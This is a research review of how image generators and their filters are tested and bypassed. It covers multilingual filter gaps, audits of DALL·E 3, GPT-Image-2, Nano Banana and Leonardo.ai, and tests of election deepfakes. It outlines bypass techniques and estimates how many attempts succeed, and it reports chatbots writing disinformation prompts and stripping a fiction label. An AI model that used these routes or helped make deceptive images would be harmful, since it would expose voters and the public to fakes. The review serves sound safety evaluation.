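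Some of the harm in PLACES depends on local norms, which neither classifier was likely to cover. Participants in Ghana objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand, a gesture people there frown on. Even a filter that translated the prompt perfectly could fail to flag it.

### Chinese prompts and apparent safety

A generator may produce no harmful pictures from prompts in some language simply because it doesn't understand them. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the comparison of diffusion models with multimodal language models, includes an example of this. The researchers turned off all external safeguards, so the results show what each model draws without them. They gave 1,184 unsafe English prompts to two diffusion models and five multimodal language models, and each model made ten images per prompt, for a total of 82,880. OpenAI's moderation service judged the images, and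 it agreed with people on 89.2% of a sample of 400.

The researchers then translated 30 of the longer prompts into Chinese, and bilingual experts corrected the translations. Each prompt's unsafe score is the share of its ten images that the moderation service flagged. Janus Pro, a multimodal language model, averaged 0.613 on the English versions and 0.197 on the Chinese ones. Two other multimodal language models, VILA-U and Janus, averaged 0.243 and 0.183 in Chinese. The two diffusion models, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, averaged 0.280 and 0.200 in English and zero in Chinese.

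According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the diffusion models had produced damaged or unrelated pictures rather than refusing prompts. To see whether poor understanding could make a model look safe, the researchers ran a separate check in English. They took 50 complicated or slangy prompts from the forum 4chan and wrote a harmless counterpart to each by replacing the unsafe words. They generated 7,000 images from the two sets, and people counted the damaged ones, such as those with meaningless pixels or illegible writing.

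| Model | Type | Damaged images, harmless prompts | Damaged images, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion model | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion model | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Janus | Multimodal language model | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | Multimodal language model | 4.5% | 0% |
| Bagel | Multimodal language model | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Janus Pro | Multimodal language model | 0% | 0% |
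| VILA-U | Multimodal language model | 0% | 0% |

Images from harmless prompts were damaged about as much as those from unsafe prompts, so the unsafe words did not cause the damage. The moderation service passed 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts. A model that often fails to draw what the prompt describes can therefore get a good safety score. The paper does not count damaged images for the Chinese prompts, so this check explains the Chinese result only by analogy. But each diffusion model made 300 images from those prompts and none were unsafe, while the same requests in English often produced unsafe images. It is hard to see a reason for this other than the models failing to draw what the Chinese prompts described.

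Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this pattern "safety-by-failure". They made harmful requests in 12 languages to models that take in images and answer in text. One model, PALO, which learned its languages mostly from translated examples late in training, gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests in Urdu and 6% in Bengali. In languages such as English and Spanish, the rates for PALO and a similar model were 24% to 33%. But PALO seldom refused requests in Urdu or Bengali, and instead gave irrelevant or repetitive answers because it had not understood them.

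The pattern reversed in Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data at every stage of its training. In English, 3% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 16% in Bengali. It understood the Bengali requests, but its safety training evidently carried over to Bengali less well than its general ability did. If image generators develop in the same way, each language they learn becomes a possible route for harmful requests until safety measures cover it.

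Developers can also add a language to an image generator with fairly little training data. *SANA 1.5* (2025) describes a diffusion model that had been trained only on English. After fine-tuning on 100,000 multilingual samples, it could follow prompts that mixed English, Chinese and emoji. Its developers use ShieldGemma to check prompts, the same filter whose classification of some of the mixed prompts changed in PLACES.

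The failure on Chinese may not extend to languages closer to English. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) notes that large image generators often learn connections between languages without explicit multilingual training. Ye and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion can produce much the same pictures from French, German and Danish prompts as from English ones, although its documentation lists English as the only supported language.

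### When changing language helps the user

A harmful picture requires a filter that allows the prompt and a generator that can depict it. If the filter catches a share c of the harmful prompts in some language, and the generator makes harmful pictures from a share g of the rest, one attempt succeeds with probability

(1 − c) × g.

Changing language makes a first attempt more likely to succeed only if this product is higher in the new language.

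English dialects hardly changed how harmful the images were when Kim and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards. Images from risky prompts in standard English had an average harm score of about 51 on their broadest image classifier, and no dialect changed that average by more than 1.8 points. Heavier use of dialect vocabulary might have a larger effect, since *DialectGen* (2025) reports that dialect prompts lowered the performance of image generators by up to 38.63%.

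If g stays the same, a user who switches to Jamaican English would get about 7% more harmful pictures past OpenAI's service, because 74.6% of the risky prompts pass instead of 70.0%. Switching to African American English would cut the number of harmful pictures that get past NSFW-T by more than half, because 11.9% of the risky prompts pass instead of 28.4%.

For Chinese, g is much lower. Janus Pro's unsafe score in Chinese was about a third of its score in English. Even if a filter missed every Chinese prompt, Chinese would be the better choice for a first attempt only if the filter caught more than 68% of the English prompts (1 − 0.197 ÷ 0.613). With the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Chinese would not be worthwhile however bad the filter was.

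A 20% chance may be worth taking for people whose English prompts have already been blocked. If they all translated their prompts into Chinese and tried once more, and the filter missed every translation, about 32% of the prevented images would be generated after all (0.197 ÷ 0.613). This assumes that the blocked prompts are as likely as the others to produce harmful images. A displaced share of that size would be substantial, but it depends on the filter missing Chinese prompts and the generator producing what they describe.

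The generator can often interpret a prompt translated into a European language, but Ye and colleagues found that the filter often can too. Their attack therefore mixes languages. It had high success rates in their own tests but did poorly in a later retest.

In chat products, a language model reads the prompt first and may write a new one for the generator. If the language model translates a Chinese request into English, a generator that handles only English can still produce the image. This may be how DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, produced more harmful images from Yiddish prompts than from English ones. Safety then depends heavily on whether the language model refuses as reliably in other languages as it does in English.

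Tests of language models suggest that protection against harmful prompts in English often does not carry over to other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the open model Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals on four open models. The gap was far wider in 2023, when researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating prompts into languages with little training data, though this comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed.

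Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling the harmful messages from the harmless ones. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

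Checking the output image avoids the language problem, but the check still has to be accurate. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that adding an image filter lowered Janus Pro's unsafe score on the long English prompts only from 0.613 to 0.443.

A company that filters prompts can check a translation, as Villa and colleagues proposed, but it should also check the original. ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts in PLACES as the students wrote them and 5.5% when they were translated into English. Flagging a prompt if either version failed would have caught 7.0%. This would also block more harmless prompts, but PLACES can't be used to estimate how many, because the students submitted only prompts that had led to pictures they considered harmful.

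## Human-checked audits of commercial image generators

Most of the success rates so far come from open generators, automated judges or both, so they are poor evidence of how often someone can get prohibited images out of ChatGPT or Gemini. In a September 2026 study of commercial products, Kharlapenko and colleagues had people check what an automated judge had flagged. They reran earlier attacks and found that most hardly worked, but they also built a better attack, which produced prohibited images on all four products in their main test.

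The researchers work for White Circle, which tests and secures generative AI systems, according to its *AI Safety for Creative Tools*. The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding that existing safeguards fail and that other people's tests are unreliable. The image labellers also came from the author team. The team is withholding the successful prompts and the unsafe images to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily check the labels.

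### How well automated judges recognise nudity

The annotators sorted about 1,300 images into three groups: no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only the last group counted as violations. The researchers compared these labels with automated judges' verdicts. Recall is the share of explicit images that a judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged images that people labeled explicit. The table gives both for nudity.

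| Generator | Explicit images in sample | NudeNet: recall | NudeNet: precision | InternVL2: recall | InternVL2: precision | Gemini: recall | Gemini: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 55% | 88% | 83% | 70% | 76% | 87% |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 8% | 67% | 79% | 35% | 70% | 67% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | 12% | 60% | 88% | 19% | 73% | 51% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | 24% | 71% | 95% | 33% | 71% | 68% |
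| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | 5% | 17% | 95% | 29% | 91% | 56% |

On Nano Banana 2, NudeNet found one of the 22 explicit images and wrongly flagged five others. InternVL2, an open multimodal language model, flagged 21 of the 22, but also about 50 of the 65 images that people did not consider explicit. Attack studies on such a product will therefore tend to report too few successes if they use NudeNet and too many if they use InternVL2.

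NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, probably because that product let through more blatant images. A good output check blocks the images that a classifier can easily recognise, so those that reach the user tend to be the ones classifiers miss. An ordinary classifier is therefore least reliable for testing the best-protected products. Benchmarks that rely on NudeNet, as the main tests of DiSCO did, could also overstate how well prompt rewriting works, because rewriting may turn blatant nudity into something subtler that NudeNet doesn't detect.

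The researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their own judge. They wrote strict criteria for each type of harm, revised them after reviewing the judge's mistakes in pilot runs, and froze them before the main comparisons. The judge scores each image from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.7 counts as a violation.

In a set of 582 sexual images, 216 of them explicit, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 improved precision from 70% to 95% but cut recall from 84% to 39%. Newer or larger models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 30% of the explicit images at the 0.7 threshold, GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242 images, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261.

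Even the chosen judge was wrong about a third to a half of the images it flagged from the OpenAI and Google products. Its recall may also be lower in practice than in the table, because the researchers deliberately added extra high-scoring images to the sample. This is why they had people confirm the main results.

### What happened to earlier attacks

The methods the researchers reran include three that train a program to write adversarial prompts. Curiosity-driven red-teaming rewards the program for finding varied failures, while FGPI and RPG-RT learn from the generator's responses to earlier prompts. The papers on these last two methods report success rates on DALL·E 3 of 85.7% for FGPI and 31.3% for RPG-RT. In the reruns, the researchers scored the images first with the kind of judge each method normally uses, then with their own judge.

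| Method | Target | Success with usual judge | Success with new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | Local test system | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | Local test system | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The local test system was a version of FLUX with OpenAI's moderation service checking both prompts and images.

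The last row exaggerates the fall because it counts images instead of prompts. Three images can come from at most three of the 33 prompts, so the comparable fall is from 52% to at most 9%, which is still large.

Inaccurate judges distorted the training as well as the scores. A program rewarded by a judge that mistakes harmless pictures for violations learns to make those pictures. When Kharlapenko and colleagues trained the programs with their own judge, the share of images counted as violations rose from 0% to 13.0% for curiosity-driven red-teaming, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI, and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT on DALL·E 3.

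Three older attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MacPrompt (Ye and colleagues' language-mixing method), produced no violations on DALL·E 3. They still worked on open models, at rates close to those in the original papers.

| Attack | Open model: original paper | Open model: rerun | DALL·E 3: usual judge | DALL·E 3: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
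| MacPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The usual judges also counted no successes on DALL·E 3, so the choice of judge did not affect this result. The attacks did not carry over from an open model to a product with several layers of safeguards. In a further test of 2,048 adversarial prompts from another attack, DREAM, the automated judge counted 0.8% of the prompts as successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2.

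These zeros don't prove the original papers were wrong. Companies update their safeguards, and the researchers say prompts that once worked often no longer do. Some of the reruns also differed from the originals. No usable code was available for FGPI, so the researchers rebuilt the method from the paper. They also rebuilt MacPrompt with a different language model, because the original models now refuse the task. For RPG-RT, they could not get the ten hand-picked prompts behind the published DALL·E 3 result, so they drew 33 others from the released collection.

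How much a result of zero shows also depends on the number of prompts tested. The SneakyPrompt collection has about 200 prompts, and if none of 200 prompts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

RPG-RT's few real successes depended heavily on the prompts it started from. Most of these successes repeated or lightly recombined pieces of human-written text. When the researchers replaced the starting prompts with simpler ones, the method had no successes. This helps the companies, because they can find published prompts and block them along with close variants.

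### Setting a stricter threshold

The local test system also made it possible to change one safeguard and keep everything else the same. OpenAI's moderation service gives each image a score for sexual content, and the system withholds any image that scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, it withholds only images rated likely to be sexual, while at 0.05 it also withholds those rated only slightly likely.

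Tightening the threshold from 0.85 to 0.05 cut the share of successful images to 0% for both trained attackers in this test, from 13.0% for curiosity-driven red-teaming and 8.3% for FGPI. Training them against the strict version did not help, because it left them almost no successes to learn from. The researchers collected 51 successful images for FGPI from 1,444 requests at the lenient threshold, but only three from 1,550 requests at the strict one.

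The success rate of the researchers' own search did not drop as sharply. At the strict threshold, 4.75% of its prompts still led to a violation, averaged over three runs, according to the automated judge. A prompt counted as successful if any of its three images was a violation, so the rate per image would be about 1.6% if the three were independent.

This experiment changed only the threshold for finished images, so it is evidence about output checks, not prompt filters. It also didn't measure how many harmless images the strict setting would withhold. It could withhold many from people whose legitimate pictures show a lot of skin. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear business writes that the generator had suddenly begun to reject ordinary product pictures. The post doesn't establish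 what Google changed, but a lower threshold would affect such pictures first.

### Nudity on four commercial products

The new attack automatically searches for general approaches to wording a request, whereas earlier methods mostly reword one prompt at a time. It first tries many approaches and keeps those that work. It then uses the best ones, unchanged, to write prompts for new scenes. Each prompt produces three images and counts as a success if at least one is a violation.

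The main test used prompts for female nudity, which all the products prohibit and people can label fairly consistently. GPT-Image-2 ran on its default moderation setting.

| Generator | Stage | Image requests | Success: automated judge | Success: confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 2,500 | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | Best approaches | 1,500 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 2,500 | 10.3% | 5.7% |
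| Nano Banana 2 | Best approaches | 1,500 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2,500 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Best approaches | 1,500 | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | Search | 2,500 | 46.1% | 40.1% |

The Leonardo.ai figure comes from the search stage, so it is best compared with search-stage figures for the other products. At that stage, prompts succeeded nearly eight times as often on Leonardo.ai as on DALL·E 3, and about 26 times as often as on GPT-Image-2. Success rates varied far more between products than between the two stages.

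In the second stage, people rejected between 35% and 45% of the successes that the automated judge had counted, which suggests that they were not trying to make the attack look good. The confirmed rates may even be too low, because people reviewed only the candidates that the judge selected and could not confirm violations that it missed. In the labelled samples, the judge missed about 30% of the explicit images from DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2.

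The paper gives no margins of error for these results. At three images per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so a rate of 3.3% means about 16 successes. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5% by chance alone. The real uncertainty is larger because the prompts came from only five approaches, and those from the same approach are likely to succeed or fail together.

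Searching over general approaches seems to matter more than which language model writes the prompts. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used the same procedure on the local test system to search over individual prompts instead, the success rate fell from 3.7% to 0.9%. When several other openly available language models wrote the prompts, the rate was 2.8% to 3.3%. This suggests that current safeguards work well against variations on a familiar prompt but less well against a new way of presenting the request.

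The study is less convincing as evidence that this attack is better than earlier ones. The search made up to 4,000 image requests per product, while the RPG-RT test on DALL·E 3 made 990 in a round of training, and the researchers did not have all the material behind the older methods. They also adjusted their judge's scoring so that near misses would guide their search. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that the products sometimes produce what they are supposed to block.

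### How many attempts an attack takes

A success rate of 3.3% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. By the retry formula, the number of independent prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p),

rounded up, where p is the success rate per prompt. The table applies this to the confirmed rates for the best approaches.

| Generator | Success rate per prompt | Average prompts until first success | Prompts for a 95% chance | Image requests for a 95% chance |
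|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 8 | 21 | 63 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 11 | 31 | 93 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 31 | 91 | 273 |

A person typing each prompt by hand would probably give up long before the 91st, but a program can easily make 273 image requests.

These numbers apply only after the search, which used 2,500 image requests per product. Counting those requests, getting the first image from GPT-Image-2 would take up to about 2,800. But the search also produced violations. At a rate of 1.5% over up to 833 prompts, it would have found about 13 on GPT-Image-2, so an attacker who wanted only one image could have stopped well before the end.

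Someone who wants many pictures needs to do the search only once. After that, each success would take about 92 image requests on average on GPT-Image-2 and about 23 on DALL·E 3. Anyone else who obtained the approaches could skip the search, at least until the company noticed and blocked them.

A company has a good chance of noticing thousands of similar requests, most of them unsuccessful, even if no single prompt looks alarming. The formula assumes that nobody intervenes between the first prompt and the last. In its system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes broader monitoring during and after use, and says it suspends some accounts when it detects continuing biological misuse. If it treated repeated attempts to make sexual images the same way, the number of attempts would be a real obstacle.

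### Violence, self-harm, hate and suicide

The search had more success with most other kinds of harm, but these results are less reliable. The automated judge flagged so many images that people did not review them all. For nearly every combination of product and harm, the researchers estimated the success rate by multiplying the judge's rate by its precision on a labelled sample. On Nano Banana 2, the judge counted 54.9% of the prompts for graphic violence as successes. People confirmed only 38% of the violent images it flagged in the sample as violations, so the adjusted rate was 20.9%.

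| Type of harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The exception is the 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3, where people checked all the successes.

The adjustment is rough. Precision is measured per image, but a prompt counts as a violation if even one of its three images is a real violation. A prompt with two or three flagged images is more likely to have at least one real violation, so multiplying by precision could make the rate too low. The adjustment also removes false alarms without adding the violations that the judge missed. For suicide on DALL·E 3, the judge missed 63% of violations.

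Some of the samples were also small. For hate and suicide on the two newer products, a single annotator labelled 30 of the images that the judge had flagged in each run. If 18 of 30 are real violations, the true precision could be from about 42% to 75%. The 31.0% figure for hate on GPT-Image-2 could then be as low as 22% or as high as 39%, even if the annotator made no mistakes.

Mistakes are likely in these categories because they depend heavily on context. Whether a red liquid is seen as blood or paint depends on the rest of the picture and on the viewer. Annotators of the DALL·E 3 images agreed least about hate.

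Comparisons between products are also uncertain. For violence and self-injury on DALL·E 3, the researchers used a different language model to write the prompts, because prompts from the usual one produced too few violations. They also stopped the DALL·E 3 runs for hate and suicide early because the prompts succeeded so easily.

Even so, the results suggest that a product's record on nudity is a poor guide to how it handles other content. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity but allowed hateful images about as often as DALL·E 3. Self-injury was the hardest category to generate on DALL·E 3 and by far the easiest on Nano Banana 2. Even if half of the 47.0% on Nano Banana 2 were labelling errors, its self-injury rate would be more than twice its nudity rate. The study has no category for deceptive images.

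### Fixed prompts and adaptive searches

OpenAI's figures are generally lower. Its system card for Images 2.5 includes results for Images 2.0, the ChatGPT counterpart of GPT-Image-2, on a fixed set of hostile prompts. OpenAI counts one outcome per prompt, while Kharlapenko and colleagues count the best of three images, so the last column converts their rates to single-image rates, assuming the three images were independent.

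| Type of harm | OpenAI's fixed prompts | Search, per prompt | Search, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content or nudity | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Violence | 1.9% | 19.1% | 6.8% |
| Self-injury | 1.5% (all self-harm) | 11.2% | 3.9% |
| Suicide | 1.5% (all self-harm) | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| Hate | 0.4% | 31.0% | 11.6% |

Per image, the search did no better than OpenAI's fixed prompts for nudity, but it did more than three times as well for violence and about 30 times as well for hate. A gap that large probably reflects different definitions as well as better prompts. The researchers are withholding their criteria for hate and suicide to prevent misuse, so others can't compare them with OpenAI's. The two tests may also have faced different safeguards. The search used OpenAI's developer interface, while a ChatGPT user's request must first get past a language model.

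OpenAI has since replaced the model. According to Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), two new versions, Sunburst and Flare, appeared in the developer interface on 8 September 2026. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not test either version.

On OpenAI's fixed test, the new versions did about as well as Images 2.0. In the sexual category, 2.07% of prompts led to an unsafe image with Images 2.0, 1.04% with Flare and 0.52% with Sunburst. These percentages fit four, two and one failures out of 193 prompts, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

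Even a clear improvement on this test would not show that the new versions resist new attacks. The test uses a fixed set of prompts, so a developer can do better on it without becoming much safer against new ones. A search for new attacks can adapt to whatever the developer changed. It can also start from approaches that worked on an earlier model, as Kharlapenko and colleagues note. A higher success rate on a newer model might then mean that the attacker had improved, not that the product had got worse. To tell which, a tester would have to run the same search on the old and new models at the same time, with the same starting point and number of requests.

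The results also age quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a page that lists the company's safety reports, already includes a system card for Images 2.6.

### Which safeguard failed

It is often hard to tell from the outside why a commercial product did or didn't return a prohibited image. For Images 2.0, OpenAI describes separate checks on the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture, and the generator's training may also make it draw something milder than the user asked for. Any of these could be responsible for the 96.7% of prompts that failed on GPT-Image-2, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the prompt filter alone.

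Successful attacks are more informative, because a prohibited image can reach the user only if every layer allows it. Each confirmed success therefore means that the prompt filter, if the product has one, missed the prompt. Such a filter missed at least 3.3% of adversarial prompts on GPT-Image-2 and at least 13.3% on DALL·E 3. The true shares could be many times higher if the output check caught most of what the filter let through.

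The strict-threshold experiment suggests that the output check provides much of the protection against trained attackers, but it used a local system whose generator and safeguards differ from those of the commercial products. OpenAI and Google could find out whether this holds for their own products by rerunning the successful approaches with one layer switched off at a time and counting how many more prohibited images appear.

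## Watchdog tests of deceptive election images

Kharlapenko and colleagues' audit covered sexual and violent content but had no category for deceptive images. Most evidence on deceptive images comes from watchdog groups, journalists and academics who prompt publicly available image generators for fake election pictures, such as an official destroying ballots or a candidate in handcuffs.

A tester may obtain a deceptive election image because the company's policy allows it, because the filter misses a plainly worded request that the policy forbids, or because the tester gets around a refusal, for example by rewording the prompt. Headline failure rates often count all three cases together, but only the third is evidence that a safeguard moved harm to another route.

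### Forty election prompts in 2024

In February 2024, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Half were for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, and half were for scenes of apparent fraud or intimidation at the polls. The researchers tried each prompt on four products, then reworded it five times to try to get a more realistic picture or, after a refusal, any picture at all. They counted a test as a safety failure if the original prompt or a reworded one produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three researchers considered realistic and potentially misleading.

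The safeguards failed in 41% of the 160 tests. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Product | Candidate prompts | Voting prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| DreamStudio | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 40 (28%) |

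The ChatGPT results are the best evidence here that a refused request can still lead to harm when reworded. With the original wording, ChatGPT produced only two pictures, both about voting and neither photorealistic, so it apparently refused the other 38 prompts. All 11 of its failures therefore came after rewording. At least nine followed a refusal, so at least half of the 18 refused voting requests succeeded within five more attempts, while none of the 20 candidate requests did. ChatGPT drew some of the reworded candidate scenes, but evidently not convincingly enough to mislead the researchers.

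Few ordinary users would go to this much trouble, since the researchers had spent a day learning how to get past safeguards. If three in ten users whose requests were refused did the same, they would obtain between 15% and 18% of the blocked voting pictures, assuming that every blocked request would have succeeded without the block.

DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but its failure rate was still lower than Midjourney's because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. A better generator with the same weak safeguards would have failed more often. Safety scores from 2024 may therefore partly reflect how badly generators drew hands and lettering at the time.

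Some of the failures were misleading voting pictures that, according to the report, did not appear to violate the companies' policies, although three of the four companies had rules on election disinformation. Several prompts described ordinary events, such as hundreds of people queuing to vote, and a picture of a long queue misleads people only if it has a false caption.

### Blocking candidates' names

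In March 2024, shortly after this report, Midjourney blocked prompts about Biden and Trump. The Center for Countering Digital Hate then retested Midjourney and ChatGPT with prompts about the two candidates and four European politicians. Its *AI election misinformation* (2024) reports that Midjourney produced misleading images in 40% of all tests and 50% of those about Biden and Trump. ChatGPT did so in 3.3% of tests, which would fit one failure in 30 or two in 60. Dawn reported that Midjourney did not respond to a request for comment.

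The testers got around Midjourney's block by describing a politician's appearance instead of naming him, and sometimes just by adding punctuation to a blocked prompt. The punctuation trick suggests that Midjourney was matching text almost exactly, as DALL·E 2's first filter seems to have done, and this flaw is fairly easy to fix.

Descriptions are harder to filter than names. A generator trained on many captioned photographs of a president can associate his face with his office, age, build and hair as well as with his name. Blocking the name removes the easiest way to request his face, but a description can still produce it. A filter for descriptions would have to identify the person described, and a strict one would also block many pictures of other elderly men in suits.

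Midjourney's failure rate for Biden and Trump was 65% before the block and 50% afterwards. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be due to chance. But the retest is weak evidence of how the block affects people who type a candidate's name, see a refusal and give up. The block could stop nearly all of them and still often fail against researchers trying to defeat it.

ChatGPT's much lower rate may be partly due to prompt rewriting. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) studied prompt rewriting on DALL·E 3, accessed through OpenAI's developer interface. Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, funded the study. The researchers turned 200 news headlines about eight US politicians into prompts and wrote a paraphrase of each prompt. They sent all 400 prompts to three services every week for 18 weeks, from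 August to the end of November 2024.

OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the 7,200 requests, Stability AI blocked 14.8% and StarryAI blocked none. OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it allowed, and only 1% of the rewritten versions still contained a politician's name. For example, it changed a prompt about Tim Walz on the campaign trail to one about a "Caucasian male politician".

OpenAI's prompt rewriting limited what users could gain by rewording a blocked prompt. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the paraphrase only 25% of the time, but the prompts that got through almost never named the politician after OpenAI rewrote them. When Stability AI blocked one version, it blocked the paraphrase 96% of the time. For most of the campaign, however, it blocked almost nothing, so users could request a named politician and succeed on the first attempt. Comparing only how often paraphrases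 got through would therefore make OpenAI's safeguard look like the worse of the two.

The study compared prompts, not finished pictures, so it does not show how many rewritten prompts still produced a recognisable likeness. Most of the headlines were not about anything scandalous, so the blocked requests must have included many that a news editor would consider harmless.

Stability AI's blocking rate rose to about 64% two weeks before the election, without any clear change in its published policy, and stayed high until two weeks afterwards. It reached 96% for people on the presidential tickets. A watchdog testing Stability AI would have found almost no protection in mid-October but a strict ban a week later. Neither test would have shown how well the filter handled reworded prompts.

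There was demand for such pictures. Greene and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that, in the month before the election, it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main tickets. That figure counts requests rather than people, and it includes jokes and repeated attempts as well as planned deception.

### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI products between February and August 2026 and repeated its image tests in October. The tests used false claims that recur in every US election, including claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud, voting by noncitizens and fake ballots that appear after the polls close.

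Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, describes its procedure in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers first asked chatbots how to make fake evidence for these claims as convincing as possible, and all of them helped. They then asked for 100 prompts that would work in any image tool. Most of the chatbots refused, on the grounds that this would spread disinformation, but xAI's chatbot Grok wrote all 100. With these prompts, every tool the researchers tried produced what Norden calls "at least a decent number" of deceptive images or other media.

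*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fakes that included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added government seals or real officials that nobody had asked for. Norden and Ahmed report examples but not success rates, so we can't tell from their accounts how often a tool failed.

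In October, the researchers reran their prompts on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, report that only one company showed real improvement. Two made convincing fakes easier to create and the others changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). These are the reported changes:

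| Product | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes produced realistic fakes of election fraud | Consistently produced cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article fits at most two of the six products. Gemini's change makes a fake harder for viewers to recognise, but doesn't involve blocking or rewriting prompts. Ahmed reports that most chatbots failed to identify AI-generated pictures, even ones they had made. Only the Meta AI result concerns a refusal that disappeared. It rests on one prompt, and a product can refuse a request one day and accept the same text later, as DALL·E 3 did for Villa and colleagues.

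Much of what the researchers found was a gap in policy rather than a bypass, although *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) presents the tests as showing how easily people can bypass election safeguards. Grok wrote the 100 prompts without anyone having to disguise the request. Its response included a note that some of the images could lead to civil unrest but that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden thinks this explanation came from the instructions that xAI publishes for the model, which forbid things such as help with building a nuclear bomb. In later runs Grok no longer gave the explanation, but it still wrote the prompts.

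This gap already existed in August 2024, when Michigan Public (2024) reported that Grok had drawn someone stuffing a ballot drop box. ChatGPT refused the same prompt because the image could appear to promote election fraud. A better filter would have blocked Grok's image only if xAI had first decided to forbid such pictures.

Two of the Brennan Center's results are real bypasses. In the first, the slower, "thinking" version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. It offered one marked as fictional instead and would not remove the mark, but the faster version removed it when the researchers asked. OpenAI has since closed this route. In October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused outright.

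The second bypass used two companies' products. Runway, an image and video generator, drew a scene of someone tampering with mail, but with ordinary letters instead of ballots. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots.

Ahmed concludes from this that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a softened picture. This is a fair objection to prompt rewriting, which tends to do better than blocking in benchmark tests where nobody edits the result. A softened picture gives a determined user something to edit. But that advantage was probably small here, because Gemini also produced convincing fakes in these tests. Someone with access to Gemini could have started with it, and an outright refusal from Runway would have given them a reason to do so.

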